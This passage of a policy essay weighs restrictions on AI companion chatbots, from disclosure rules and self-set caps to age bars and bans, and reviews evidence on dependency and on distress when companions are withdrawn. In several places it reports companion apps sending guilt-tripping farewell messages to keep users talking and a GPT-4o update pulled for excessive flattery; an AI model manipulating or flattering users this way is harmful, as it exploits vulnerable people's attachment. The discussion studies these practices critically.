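A restriction can also hurt the people it is supposed to protect. Dworkin argues in his review that criminal punishment condemns people as well as deterring them, and that imprudent people don't deserve condemnation. Conly would often prefer to target suppliers, by banning cigarette production instead of pursuing smokers. Dworkin considers this an improvement, but imagines a manufacturer asking why he should go to jail for supplying people who seek out his product and pay a lot for it.

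Even if a limit on companions penalises only companies, users will still take it to mean that their government considers the relationship a disorder. Some of them already face stigma, and a restriction that added to it could isolate them further. Rules about particular design features, such as a ban on guilt-tripping messages, carry less of this risk than rules about addicts because the criticism falls on the company that wrote the messages.

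A developer may also impose a limit because it fears lawsuits or bad publicity, and then describe the limit as care. By Dworkin's definition this isn't paternalistic, since the user's good isn't the only reason for it. That makes the limit less insulting, but it also gives users less reason to trust it. A company worried about liability may want to end any conversation that looks risky, but a user who mentions suicide may badly need the conversation to continue. Teo and colleagues add that American and European law doesn't make clear who is responsible when a companion harms someone, so a company can't be sure what would protect it from liability.

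Sunstein thinks officials who change how people's choices are arranged should say what they are doing. If companies were equally open about their limits on AI companionship and published their evidence, outsiders could check whether the limits were helping users, whatever the companies' motives.

### Conditions for restricting an adult

On the present evidence, people can agree about a good deal without settling the dispute between Mill and Conly. A ban on companionship as a whole fails by both standards, and a rule against manipulative goodbyes can pass by both. They disagree about limits on people who know what they are doing and are probably harming themselves. For adults, four conditions seem reasonable, and a paternalistic restriction should meet all of them:

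1. There is evidence that the person's choice is impaired, apart from the fact that it looks like a bad choice.
2. The harm is serious, and likely for the people whom the restriction covers.
3. No milder measure would do the job.
4. The person can opt out or appeal.

The first condition rules out hard paternalism, so Conly would reject it. The argument for the condition is that close attachments are more like religious faith or decisions about medical treatment than like trans fats, because people build their lives around these attachments and want very different things from them.

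A small average loss doesn't meet the second condition, even if it adds up over many users. A terrible outcome that happens to very few users doesn't meet it either, unless the company or regulator can tell who is at risk.

The third condition follows a rule that Dworkin once proposed and Conly quotes: if society can achieve its aim without restricting liberty, it must do so, even at great expense or inconvenience. Conly replies that gentle methods have drawbacks too, and that people might sometimes prefer a firm rule to constant nagging. This is a fair point about pop-ups, but letting users choose a hard stop at midnight instead of six reminders would easily meet it.

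Soft paternalism implies an opt-out, because a person who, like the man at the bridge, turns out to be choosing freely needs some way to show it. If the opt-out worked immediately, the widower would use it at eleven every night, so a delay of a day is reasonable. A delay of six months would amount to a ban. When someone seems to be in immediate danger, an opt-out could leave them unprotected, so they should instead be able to appeal quickly to a human with the power to lift the limit.

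Reminders, caps that users set for themselves, and rules against manipulation don't have to meet these conditions, because they don't override anyone's choice. A small developer that never offers a romantic persona doesn't have to meet them either. But a company with few real competitors should hold itself to them much as a regulator would, and so should any company that ends a relationship a user already has.

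Manzini and colleagues say developers should take special care with some users, including the recently bereaved. The widower's grief is a good reason not to exploit him, but it doesn't make him incompetent. Bereaved people can sell their houses or get married, and their friends can only advise them to wait. If he relies on the chatbot without being dependent on it, there is no sign that his choice is impaired, and nobody should limit how long he uses it.

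Suppose he is dependent on the chatbot, and has tried to cut down and failed. The first condition is probably met. The second is less certain, because he may be losing his sister, but the chatbot may also be helping him through the winter. The third isn't met yet if nobody has offered him a usage cap that takes a day to remove. If he accepts one, he has restricted himself. If he refuses, stops going to work and barely eats, and the chatbot is clearly making things worse, a temporary limit would be justified, with fair warning and someone to appeal to. A permanent ban would not be justified, because if he had a month to think clearly and then chose to go back, the first condition would no longer hold.

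## Forms of restriction and what each one targets

The mildest restriction on an AI companion is a written reminder that it is software, and the strongest keeps the product off the market. The forms in between target different steps of the argument. A ban on guilt-tripping messages targets step 1, the creation of dependency. A nightly time limit targets step 2 and is meant to give the user more time for other people. Legislators have enacted or proposed most of these forms since 2025, mainly for children, for whom step 5 is easiest to accept. Some of the children's rules also affect adults.

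### Notices and reminders

Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found that all twelve laws require providers to tell users they are talking to an AI. All twelve also require a procedure for recognising users who mention suicide or self-harm and referring them to crisis services. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

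*Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), a California law, requires a provider to notify users that its chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person would be misled, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. If the provider knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them to take a break at least every three hours.

Disclosure can weaken step 1 only if people become dependent because they mistake the chatbot for a person, and that usually isn't the reason. The widower, for example, has always known that he is talking to a chatbot. Tech Policy Press' *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won't Protect Users From AI Companion* warns that disclosure can backfire, because knowing that a system is artificial can make people, particularly socially anxious people, trust it and confide in it more.

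Break reminders target the habit of carrying on without thinking. California's rule requires one after three hours, so the widower's two hours a night would never trigger one, even if the rule covered adults. The best argument for notices and reminders is that hardly anyone loses much from them. A New York State Senate bill would add a warning that companions can foster dependency, though nobody has shown that such a warning would reduce it.

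### Limits that users set for themselves

A cap the user chooses targets another part of step 1, the struggle to cut down. It also avoids step 5, because the user has consented. It mainly hurts companies that earn money from long conversations.

Optional time limits have some of the best evidence, though it comes from social media. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, limits that took effect the next day cut use by 22 minutes a day. There seems to be demand for similar limits among young users of AI companions. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) reports a survey of 970 French people aged 11 to 17. Of those who used AI companions, 59% said they spent more time on them than they would like. The figure for general-purpose chatbots was 45%. Galissaire cautions that this isn't evidence of addiction, but people can benefit from a cap they want without being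 addicted.

Legislators have been more interested in giving parents the controls. The CHATBOT Act, a bill two US senators introduced in April 2026, would let parents set time limits and turn off rewards and push notifications. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), from the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), supports this approach because families and children differ.

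That is a good reason to prefer parental controls to a single national limit, but parents can't limit a habit they don't know about. In the French survey, 40% of 11- and 12-year-olds said they used general-purpose AI at least weekly, compared with 26% according to parents. Only 32% of parents felt they had enough support to help their children with AI.

### Removing particular behaviours

New York has the most detailed rules on what a chatbot may not do. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve categories of feature that providers may not offer to minors. A chatbot may not suggest that it is alive or has human emotions, imply that it has a personal relationship with the user, make emotional appeals, flatter, or ask unprompted questions about the user's feelings. It also may not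 encourage users to keep their conversations secret, isolate themselves, or avoid getting help from suitable adults. Two other categories, on sexual material and on promoting self-harm or drug use, would be justified even if nobody became dependent on a chatbot.

The ban on emotional appeals acts on step 1, and the ban on encouraging isolation acts on step 2. Both bans are well supported. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiments, manipulative farewell messages kept people talking, often by annoying them. The Flourish app functioned without such messages, and few users would miss them, except those who want a jealous character in a story.

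The rules against warmth take more away from users. Kirk and colleagues' trial gives some support for reducing even moderate warmth. But New York also prohibits replies framed as the chatbot's personal opinions, even when the user asks for one. If a child asks which of two books the chatbot prefers, it can't state a preference, and it is hard to see how doing so would make anyone dependent.

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit organisation, told the Associated Press that several of the categories are broad or undefined. In ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), Gluck asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". In *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (2026), Brinsa gives one of the Forum's examples, a chatbot that tells a child, "I'm proud of you for telling me that."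 The remark could be flattery or what a frightened child needs to hear.

The European Commission's proposed KIDS Act, published on 17 September 2026, defines what it forbids partly by the effect on the user. Providers would have to avoid simulating relationships with minors in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). The proposal still needs the support of the European Parliament and member states (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*).

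China's rules on human-like AI services also focus on effects, and cover adults. Five government agencies issued the rules, which took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). TechRadar reports that they forbid services to induce dependence or "damage users' real interpersonal relationships". They also restrict romantic AI relationships involving children.

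That is very close to steps 1 and 2 of the argument. But a company can't easily tell whether the widower has stopped ringing his sister, or whether the chatbot is the reason. A list of forbidden features is much easier to enforce, though it will ban some harmless behaviour and allow some that is harmful.

### The trouble with forgetting

Both New York and the European Commission want to limit chatbots' memory of what minors tell them. Under New York's law, a chatbot may not use personal or health information that a minor disclosed more than twelve hours ago, or in any earlier session. The KIDS Act would by default stop chatbots from using what a minor said in earlier conversations, except where safety requires it.

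Limits on memory might weaken the bond that users form by confiding in a companion, because a companion that forgets is easier to replace. But memory had almost no effect on attachment in Kirk and colleagues' trial, so there is little evidence yet for restricting such a useful feature.

Brinsa cites another example from the Future of Privacy Forum, in which a child mentions a peanut allergy and the next day asks about a sweet that contains peanuts. New York's law may prevent the chatbot from using the earlier conversation to warn the child. Roeingh describes a child who disclosed suicidal thoughts the previous evening. The KIDS Act's safety exception should cover both children. New York's memory rule has no such exception and should have one.

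### Prompts towards other people

A chatbot could also encourage human contact by asking the widower whether he has spoken to his sister this week. This acts on step 2. Such questions are a minor burden for most users, though they may be painful for someone who has nobody to ring.

Nobody has yet shown that such prompts increase the time people spend together. The Canadian students became less lonely when researchers gave them someone to text, which is much more help than a suggestion. A prompt that gave the time and place of a local bereavement group would probably work better than general advice to see friends.

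New York's law makes good prompts harder to write. If a fifteen-year-old tells a chatbot on Monday that she has quarrelled with her best friend, the law bars the chatbot from using that information on Tuesday to ask whether they have made up, although the question might help her keep the friend.

Some developers have written this kind of encouragement into their own rules, which apply to adults too. Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, the model should give it while helping the person find support elsewhere. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section on respecting users' real-world ties to its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The section discourages replies that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance.

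These policies fit the argument from dependency better than most of the laws, because they allow comfort and focus on what it might replace. But a company can rewrite its policy at any time, and a written policy doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it.

### Time limits

An imposed time limit targets step 2 by freeing hours the user could spend with other people. Tech Policy Press' *AI Chatbots Are Not Therapists* proposes ending conversations after a set period and capping the number per day, but concedes that users may find workarounds.

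Time caps most hurt people who have little else to do with the time. A one-hour cap would take away half of the housebound woman's conversation, and she might only watch more television instead. It would also treat the two versions of the widower alike, although only one of them is dependent. No trial has tested whether capping companion use leads people to spend more time with each other.

ITIF advises governments not to regulate time limits but supports tools that let parents set them. The equivalent for adults would be a cap that users set themselves, which the evidence so far favours over a compulsory one. The KIDS Act includes a cap of an hour a day, but Smalley describes it as a condition of the supervised social media accounts that 13- and 14-year-olds could hold.

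### Age bars

An age bar mainly addresses step 5, because it restricts only people whose choices others may more easily override. It doesn't make the product less likely to create dependency in those who can still use it.

A version of the GUARD Act, a US bill, would bar minors from AI companions entirely. Tech Policy Press' *AI Is Not Social Media. New Child Safety Laws Should Reflect That* explains that providers would have to verify that every companion user was an adult, and couldn't rely on a stated date of birth. Members of the European Parliament have proposed a minimum age of 16 for using companions unless parents consent, according to the European Parliament's *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors*. The milder KIDS Act would ban children under 13 from most social media accounts but let them use AI companions through parental controls. Galissaire questions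 whether there is evidence to justify the difference.

Companies can also impose a bar themselves, as Character.AI did when it closed open-ended chat to minors.

Age bars protect children who would otherwise have become dependent, but they also take support from children who were using a companion safely. They don't keep all children out. In the French survey, 16% of 11- and 12-year-olds regularly used AI companions, although most of these services set a minimum age of 13. LaCasse, in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*, reports that teenagers have found fairly easy ways around Australia's social media ban. A bar may still reduce use, but the children who get around it may be the most attached, and they would have a reason to hide their use from adults.

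### No companionship at all

A ban on companion chatbots would prevent dependency on them, at least among people who obeyed it. It would also take the most from people who benefit from them, so the case for a ban depends most heavily on step 4, the claim that restriction does more good than harm.

New York comes close to such a ban for minors. A chatbot can still help with homework, but it can't imply a personal relationship, and the attorney general may prohibit any other feature that "simulates companionship". European officials agree more about the aim of their proposal than its wording might suggest. Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* reports that Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors. Roeingh, however, reads the text as not restricting companionship itself.

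Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) proposes treating companions more like medicines, with approval before sale and a power to recall products already on the market. Most recalls in other industries are voluntary, and the threat of a compulsory one gives companies a reason to test carefully. But while a recalled car can be repaired and returned to its owner, recalling a companion could end a relationship, so a regulator would need stronger evidence of harm to order a recall than to refuse approval.

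| Rule | Does it cover adults? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | Yes for the AI notice; break reminders are for known minors | In force |
| The twelve state laws, including California's | Yes for AI notices and crisis referral; most rules on dependency are for minors | Three in force, nine from 2027 |
| New York's S9051B | Only adults whose age the provider hasn't established | In force from 1 January 2027 |
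| The EU's KIDS Act | Only adults whose age the provider hasn't established | Proposal |
| China's rules on human-like AI | Yes, with further limits for children | In force since 15 July 2026 |

### Dependency takes longer than a test

A company can check within a day whether its chatbot makes users feel guilty for leaving, much as De Freitas and colleagues did. Finding out whether it makes people dependent takes much longer, because the harm may come from hundreds of replies that each look fine. Roeingh imagines a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed them, and invites them to come back whenever they feel misunderstood. A reviewer who saw only one of those messages might approve it.

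Users' first impressions can also mislead. A company that tested Kirk and colleagues' warmer models for only ten minutes would have seen users' early pleasure but missed their growing sadness at parting.

OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance to its standard tests for new models. The tests grade a model's replies to people who already seem attached to it. They can catch a model that encourages someone to drop their friends, but they can't show whether six months of acceptable replies would leave a user dependent. A language model could simulate the user's side of those conversations overnight, but that wouldn't show whether a real person would start to neglect family or friends.

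Goutbeek, in *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, proposes independent assessments of companion design, modelled on Europe's safety ratings for new cars. Ratings would help people choose between products, and assessors could easily score whether a companion manipulates users who try to say goodbye. But a laboratory crash test shows damage within seconds, and no comparable test exists for friendships that lapse slowly.

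The KIDS Act would require providers to assess risks before release and monitor them afterwards. This is sensible, but small firms would be exempt from the monitoring, even though they can have very devoted users. China requires a safety assessment before launch and another when a service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. Some people may have been using the service for months by the second assessment.

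A service of that size could also run a trial. If a warmer version produced one extra case of the dependency pattern for every 23 users, as in Kirk and colleagues' trial, and about a fifth of users showed the pattern anyway, a company would need roughly 1,500 people on each version to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The total of 3,000 is 3% of 100,000 users. The company could release the colder version widely and offer the warmer one to a consenting trial group for several months. It would still have to ask people about their friends and family, because its records cover only how often they talk to the chatbot.

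New York avoids much of this difficulty by regulating what the chatbot writes, so investigators can look for violations in a transcript. But a company could comply and still make people dependent in a way that legislators hadn't thought of. Brinsa also reports uncertainty about whether a single unexpected reply could make a provider liable. California's newer chatbot law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, instead requires reasonable measures, risk assessments and independent audits.

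### Adults under rules for children

New York's list protects minors, but providers must give every user the restricted version until they have established that that user is an adult. The KIDS Act would work similarly, as Galissaire (2026) explains in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*, and so would the *SAFE KIDS Act*, a US bill (Office of Senator Curtis, 2026).

New York's definition also covers most general assistants, since it includes any generative AI system that holds an ongoing, adaptive conversation. It exempts customer service, internal business use, and technical tools that can't respond on other topics. If the widower lived in New York and didn't prove his age, the assistant that helped with the pension papers couldn't use anything personal he had told it about his wife the day before.

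This needn't be paternalism towards him, because legislators adopted the rule to protect children, but it still burdens him. Suppose a service has 900 adult users and 100 minors, and a fifth of the adults won't go through an age check. The rule then restricts 180 adults to protect 100 minors. That might be justified for blocking sexual material, but it is much harder to justify for a ban on personal opinions.

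Some adults have good reasons to refuse an age check. People tell companions things they have told nobody else, and the check may attach their name to what they said. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the CHAT Act* cites a breach that exposed government ID photos used for age checks on Discord, a chat platform, and a leak of intimate conversations from 400,000 users of two companion apps. To limit the risk, New York requires providers to delete the information after the check and to offer at least one method that needs no government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the provider. It doesn't accept a user's own statement that they are an adult.

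Tobey and colleagues report that most of the twelve state laws apply their child protections only if the provider knows or has grounds to think that the user is under 18. This spares adults an age check, but children can escape the rules by lying about their age, and companies have little incentive to find out which users are minors.

ITIF proposes instead that parents mark a device as a child's when they set it up. Apps would receive that signal, so adults wouldn't have to prove their age. This is the best answer to the privacy problem, and critics of chatbots shouldn't dismiss it just because ITIF dislikes much of their programme. But it is voluntary, so it wouldn't protect a child whose parents never turned it on.

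Legislators could avoid part of the problem by applying some rules to everyone. Unrequested guilt trips benefit neither adults nor children, so a ban on them needs no age check. Age checks could then apply only to features acceptable for adults but not for children, such as sexual role-play. Georgia already does something like this, requiring providers to estimate age only where it is proportionate to the risk of access to sexually explicit features.

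### What the dependency argument can support

The argument from dependency most strongly supports rules that stop AI companions from making users feel guilty for leaving or discouraging their other relationships. These rules target steps 1 and 2 directly, and most users lose nothing they wanted. The argument supports self-set caps equally well, because they help people who are struggling to cut down without restricting anyone else. It also supports prompts towards human contact, though nobody knows yet how well they work.

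Lowering a chatbot's default warmth is harder to judge. There is trial evidence that it would prevent some dependency, but many people use chatbots for their warmth, so adults who ask for more should be able to have it.

New York's limits on memory and opinions go beyond the evidence on dependency, as do compulsory time limits for adults, which also apply to people who are reliant but not dependent. An age bar needs a separate argument about what adults may decide for children and whether children would be better off without any companion. A general ban would need evidence, which existing studies don't provide, that companionship harms most of its users or harms a minority so badly that everyone else should give it up.

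## What happens when companionship is limited or withdrawn

Step 4 of the argument is that restriction would prevent the user's long-term loss without causing a greater one. Whether that is true depends on how much it hurts to lose an AI companion, and on whether people who lose one then spend more time with others. Researchers know a fair amount about the first two weeks after a loss, but very little about whether people spend more time with others afterward.

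### The first two weeks

In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compiled 30 cases in which a company changed or ended a companion that people were already using. These happened on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. In eleven cases, the company ended a service, character or model. In others, it capped messages, shortened the stored chat history or blocked romantic conversations. Half of the cases had a safety or regulatory reason, and most of the rest had a commercial one.

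For 19 of these events, the researchers collected about seven million posts and comments from Reddit forums about the platforms, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it. Software flagged language that suggested anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness or suicidal thoughts. The researchers used an interrupted time series, which compares what happened after an event with what the earlier trend would have predicted. If the share of anxious posts was already rising, only an increase beyond that trend counted. Bad news or a holiday might upset everyone at once, so they also tracked forums about films, mental health and Amazon's voice assistant Alexa.

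After an average event, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10.1%, and the odds that it expressed suicidal thoughts rose by 11.5%. If the software had been flagging two posts in every hundred as suicidal, an 11.5% rise in the odds would bring that to only about 2.2. The estimate for suicidal expression is uncertain, with a plausible range from a 1% fall to a 25% rise.

The effects depended heavily on what users lost. After events that removed or restricted a feature that supported the relationship, as when Replika stopped erotic role-play, the odds of suicidal expression were 45.6% higher than after other events, adjusting for each forum's starting level. Practical help from the company, such as a way to export chats or keep the old model for a while, also mattered. The odds of lonely posts were 49.2% higher where the company offered no such help than where it offered some. Both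 comparisons rest on few events, so the true differences could be much smaller or larger.

Some of the distress faded quickly. At the estimated rates, the extra stress would disappear in about two weeks, and the extra loneliness among users without help in about ten days. Suicidal expression showed no clear decline in that time. The declines in stress and loneliness could also have occurred because the unhappiest members left the forum.

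These are public posts, not diagnoses, and a change may bring upset people to a forum where they had never posted before. That would raise the share of distressed posts even if nobody's mental health had changed. Do and colleagues also included events only if users had protested, unless people had lost access entirely. This leaves out restrictions that nobody minded, so the averages probably overstate the harm of a typical one. The averages also combine restrictions meant to protect children with those made because a company had run out of money.

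Two weeks of distress could still be justified if it prevented years of loss. But the distress is itself a harm, so a larger share of users must be suffering from companionship before restricting it does more good than harm. Even a few suicides caused by withdrawal could outweigh a great deal of benefit to everyone else.

### Replika, GPT-4o and Character.AI

In February 2023, Replika's maker, Luka, removed erotic role-play without warning after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about children. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026), an account of research by De Freitas and colleagues, reports that adult subscribers in other countries lost the feature too, and that some took this as a romantic rejection. The share of negative posts on the Replika forum rose from 13% in the 30 days before the change to 38% in the 30 days after. In March, Luka let only people who had joined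 before February go back to the old version.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 when it launched GPT-5, which many users found colder. The share of negative posts rose from 20% to 33%, a smaller change than in Replika's case. Users campaigned under the hashtag #Keep4o to get the old model back, but few talked of taking their companion elsewhere. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) offers two reasons, that ChatGPT was central to their work or study and that they thought the companion could exist only there. OpenAI restored GPT-4o to paying users within days, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

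In October 2025, under legal and regulatory pressure that followed the suicide of a 14-year-old user, Character.AI limited under-18s to two hours of chat a day. In late November it closed open-ended chat to them and offered Stories, a form of interactive fiction, in its place. Stories is little use to teenagers who used the chat to confide in somebody, though it may satisfy those who were there for the plot.

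### Whether people go back to each other

No published trial seems to have randomly assigned users of companion chatbots to stop or cut down. The closest is *Engagement Is Not Transfer* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which studied 40 autistic children aged five to nine who had already used a companion robot called Qrobot. Families were randomly assigned either to keep the robot or to give it up for eight weeks.

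Anxiety fell among the children who kept the robot, but those who gave it up improved more in social motivation, in understanding emotions and in empathy towards other people. Step 4 predicts both these gains and the loss of some comfort. However, the researchers didn't log how the children spent their time, and they accept that parents may have made up for the robot's absence by doing more with their children, whereas the widower has no parent to do this for him.

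For adults, the best evidence is still the two-week break from AI assistants in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. Of those who took the break, 41.5% later said their social lives had improved, and 42.3% reported little or no change. Some had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of asking AI. But the trial admitted only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the most attached users, and a fifth of participants had never used AI socially.

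Research on Facebook is a rougher comparison. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott and colleagues paid American users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. This freed about an hour a day, and people spent more time with friends and family but also watching television alone. Their well-being rose slightly, by about 0.09 standard deviations. Several weeks after the experiment, they were still using Facebook about a fifth less than the control group.

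So people don't necessarily rush back to a product once they can, and they spend some of the time they save with other people. But Facebook is a weak comparison for AI companions. Someone who leaves Facebook still has the same friends and a reason to ring them, because the site was one of the ways they kept in touch. Losing a chatbot gives the widower no new reason to ring anyone. The Facebook users had also agreed to leave and knew they could return after four weeks.

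People who try to give up chatbots on their own report mixed results. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) examined 79 Reddit entries that rated ways of quitting. Breaking the habit directly, often by deleting the app, helped in 13 entries and didn't help in 15. Only seven entries were about making real connections, though one person had "replaced AI with gratifying relationships". *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) describes teenagers who stop using Character.AI and come back days or weeks later, often when their mood gets worse.

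Such forums attract people who are struggling to quit, and many others probably stop without much trouble. In the year-long survey by Zhang and colleagues, 108 of the 439 people who answered the follow-up had stopped using chatbots. The survey can't show whether they began to see more of their friends.

The second half of step 4 is therefore plausible for people who have someone to go back to, though nobody has shown that it holds even for them. There is no evidence that it holds for someone like the housebound woman.

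### Moving to another app

A user who loses one companion may find another. Do and colleagues describe Banks's survey of 58 users of Soulmate, a companion app that closed. The users often spoke of the closure as a death and tried to recreate the companion on another platform. In July 2026, new rules in China led ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen to close their companion features. Some users tried to revive their partners by loading old chats into other apps, according to Fortune's *'I still miss him'* (2026).

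The people who most mind losing a companion may be the most likely to replace it. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants who felt sadder about parting from the chatbot were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, and the link was stronger among those who had talked to a warmer version. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a ban on one product might move its most dependent users to other products and mainly stop people who were doing fine from using a companion.

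The new service may be less careful than the old one. When De Freitas and colleagues tested how companion apps respond to a goodbye, some manipulated users several times as often as others. Suppose a companion is harming 100 people, and a restriction leads 60 of them to switch to an app that does twice as much harm. The total harm rises by a fifth, even though 40 people have escaped it. In general, restriction reduces harm only if

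share who move < 1 ÷ (harm of the new service ÷ harm of the old one)

and that is before counting any distress. Nobody has measured either number. Researchers could get the first by following a few hundred users for six months after a closure and asking what they use now.

Migration to other services is a much bigger problem for bans than for design rules. A user who loses an AI boyfriend has an obvious reason to look for another, but hardly anyone will switch apps because the boyfriend no longer complains when they say goodnight. Equal rules for all suppliers would also help by leaving users fewer careless services to choose from, though they wouldn't stop someone from running a downloadable model at home.

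### Grief or craving?

Supporters and opponents of restriction can both point to users' distress. Supporters can argue that it proves dependency, since distress at losing access is part of what emotional dependency means. Some users are struggling. Boles reports that among posts expressing loss of an attachment, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with terms such as "can't cope".

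Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) describes a woman named Chen who modelled a Doubao companion on an ex-boyfriend and exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it. The habit made her cling to the past instead of helping her move on. When Doubao closed the feature, she joined a campaign group and moved her data to another ByteDance app. She also paid for a new version on a third platform, but would gladly pay to have the original back.

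Opponents can reply that people also mourn what was good for them, as the widower mourned his wife. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports that Replika users in one study expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology, such as a favourite app or voice assistant, but not to be noticeably more disappointed by losing it. Among the things they were asked about, they expected to mourn only a pet more. Sixth Tone also interviewed a student who had talked to her companion for more than five hours a day and said it had pulled her out of a spiral of self-doubt.

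Both sides expect distress, so distress alone can't show which is right. It is more informative to look at what the person misses. If almost any chatbot would do, the feeling is closer to a craving, whereas the #Keep4o users wanted one in particular. Even that isn't conclusive, because people can prefer one version of something they are addicted to, as smokers prefer certain brands. Asking people six months later would help more. Someone who is sleeping better, seeing friends and glad to be rid of the chatbot was probably dependent on it in a bad way, while someone who has recovered their routine and still thinks life was better with it has probably lost something of value. Chen's case might well involve both harmful dependence and the loss of something valuable.

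Part of the distress also comes from how companies behave. The student understood the business and legal reasons for the closure, but thought such a blunt ending disregarded what users had put into the relationship. Because this anger is about the company's conduct, it is weak evidence of whether the attachment was healthy.

Distress is a harm on either view, but how long the harm lasts depends on which view is right. If the widower merely craves the chatbot, the worst may be over in a few weeks. If it was good for him, he goes without its benefits long after he has stopped being upset, and a study of only the first two weeks would not detect that loss.

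### Never offering and taking away

Taking a companion away from someone who has had it for two years harms them in ways that never offering one doesn't. They grieve, and they lose a listener they had already told their whole story. Still, the user ends up without a companion either way, and some of the sense that withdrawal is worse may be status quo bias, which also distorts people's answers about the experience machine.

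If step 2 is right and the companion has displaced some of the user's friendships, the people a restriction is meant to help will also have the fewest others to turn to when it takes effect. A restriction that comes before the relationship starts avoids this problem. One that comes afterwards has to help users rebuild those friendships, or it leaves them worse off than if they had kept the companion or never had one.

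This difference can't make withdrawal wrong in every case. If it did, a company could protect a harmful product by making it painful to leave. A better conclusion is that the company owes existing users more than it owes new ones, and should bear the cost of ending the service carefully.

One compromise is to let existing users keep a feature but not offer it to new ones, as Luka did in March 2023. This spares existing users the loss and stops new relationships from forming, but the feature may be harming some of the people who keep it. For adults, a company could also offer caps that users set for themselves, which would give some help to those who want to leave.

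Companions also disappear for reasons unrelated to protecting users. Eleven of Do and colleagues' 30 events had commercial or organisational reasons, and a start-up can fail at any time. The widower's choice may therefore be between a planned ending now and an unplanned one later. Knox and colleagues count vulnerability to a shutdown as a harmful trait of companions in its own right. A firm that launches a companion without a plan for ending it takes a risk with its users' feelings from the first day. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* points out that researchers take the same risk when they pay for participants' subscriptions and then stop.

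### How to withdraw a companion carefully

A company's first duty to users is to give them notice. In 20 of the 30 events, users got no adequate warning. Soulmate gave about a week. Qwen gave six days, if the dates in ChinaTechNews' *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (2026) are right. Do and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and others in which a warning reduced people's sense of loss when an immersive AI interaction ended, particularly among those who were more attached. In Do and colleagues' own data, poor communication didn't make the first day worse, but signs of depression grew faster afterward. No one has tested how long the notice should be, but a month seems a reasonable minimum for a companion someone has had for years.

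Urgent danger is an exception. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days in April 2025 because it made the model too flattering. If a chatbot is encouraging users to harm themselves, the company should stop it the same afternoon and explain afterwards.

Users should also be able to export their conversations. The widower's chats may contain stories about his wife that he has never told anyone else, and deleting them would be a second loss. Inflection, the maker of the chatbot Pi, provided export tools when it turned to business customers. Doubao gave users three months to move their characters to its sister app, while Qwen's users lost their past conversations. Export makes it easier to rebuild a companion on a worse service, but the stories are his, and a determined user could copy them by hand anyway.

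Tapering is harder to get right. Character.AI's two-hour limit gave teenagers a few weeks to adjust, though no study has shown whether that reduced their distress. It is probably better to gradually reduce users' time with a companion than to gradually change its personality. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, found that 22% of discussions about models concerned companions whose personality seemed to drift. One user came back after a break and thought "he feels kinda...different?" Making a companion slightly colder every week might only prolong the user's loss.

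People also need to know when an ending is final. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) found that users who thought a change was reversible could get stuck in long cycles of trying to fix it, while those who chose a clear and final ending found closure more easily. OpenAI's decision to restore GPT-4o in August may have been kind at the time, but it may have proved cruel by February, when the company retired the model. The need for a final ending is hard to reconcile with the idea that adults should be able to appeal against a restriction. The best solution is to hear appeals before the final date and then keep to that date. A last conversation would also help some people. Fortune reports that Li Linlin, who lost an AI boyfriend after two years and about 700,000 words of messages, never got to say goodbye.

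Human support is the most important kind of help, and it seems to be the kind companies provide least. At a minimum, a company should have trained staff available for the first two weeks and a way to quickly connect anyone who mentions suicide to a crisis service. It could also direct the widower to a bereavement group while he still has the chatbot, so that he can go once or twice before he needs it. A company that has run out of money can't pay for any of this, so Knox and colleagues suggest arranging protection in advance, through insurance that keeps the system running or a contract to release its code. When the maker of Moxie, a robot for children aged five to ten, lost its funding, it released software intended to keep the robots working at a basic level.

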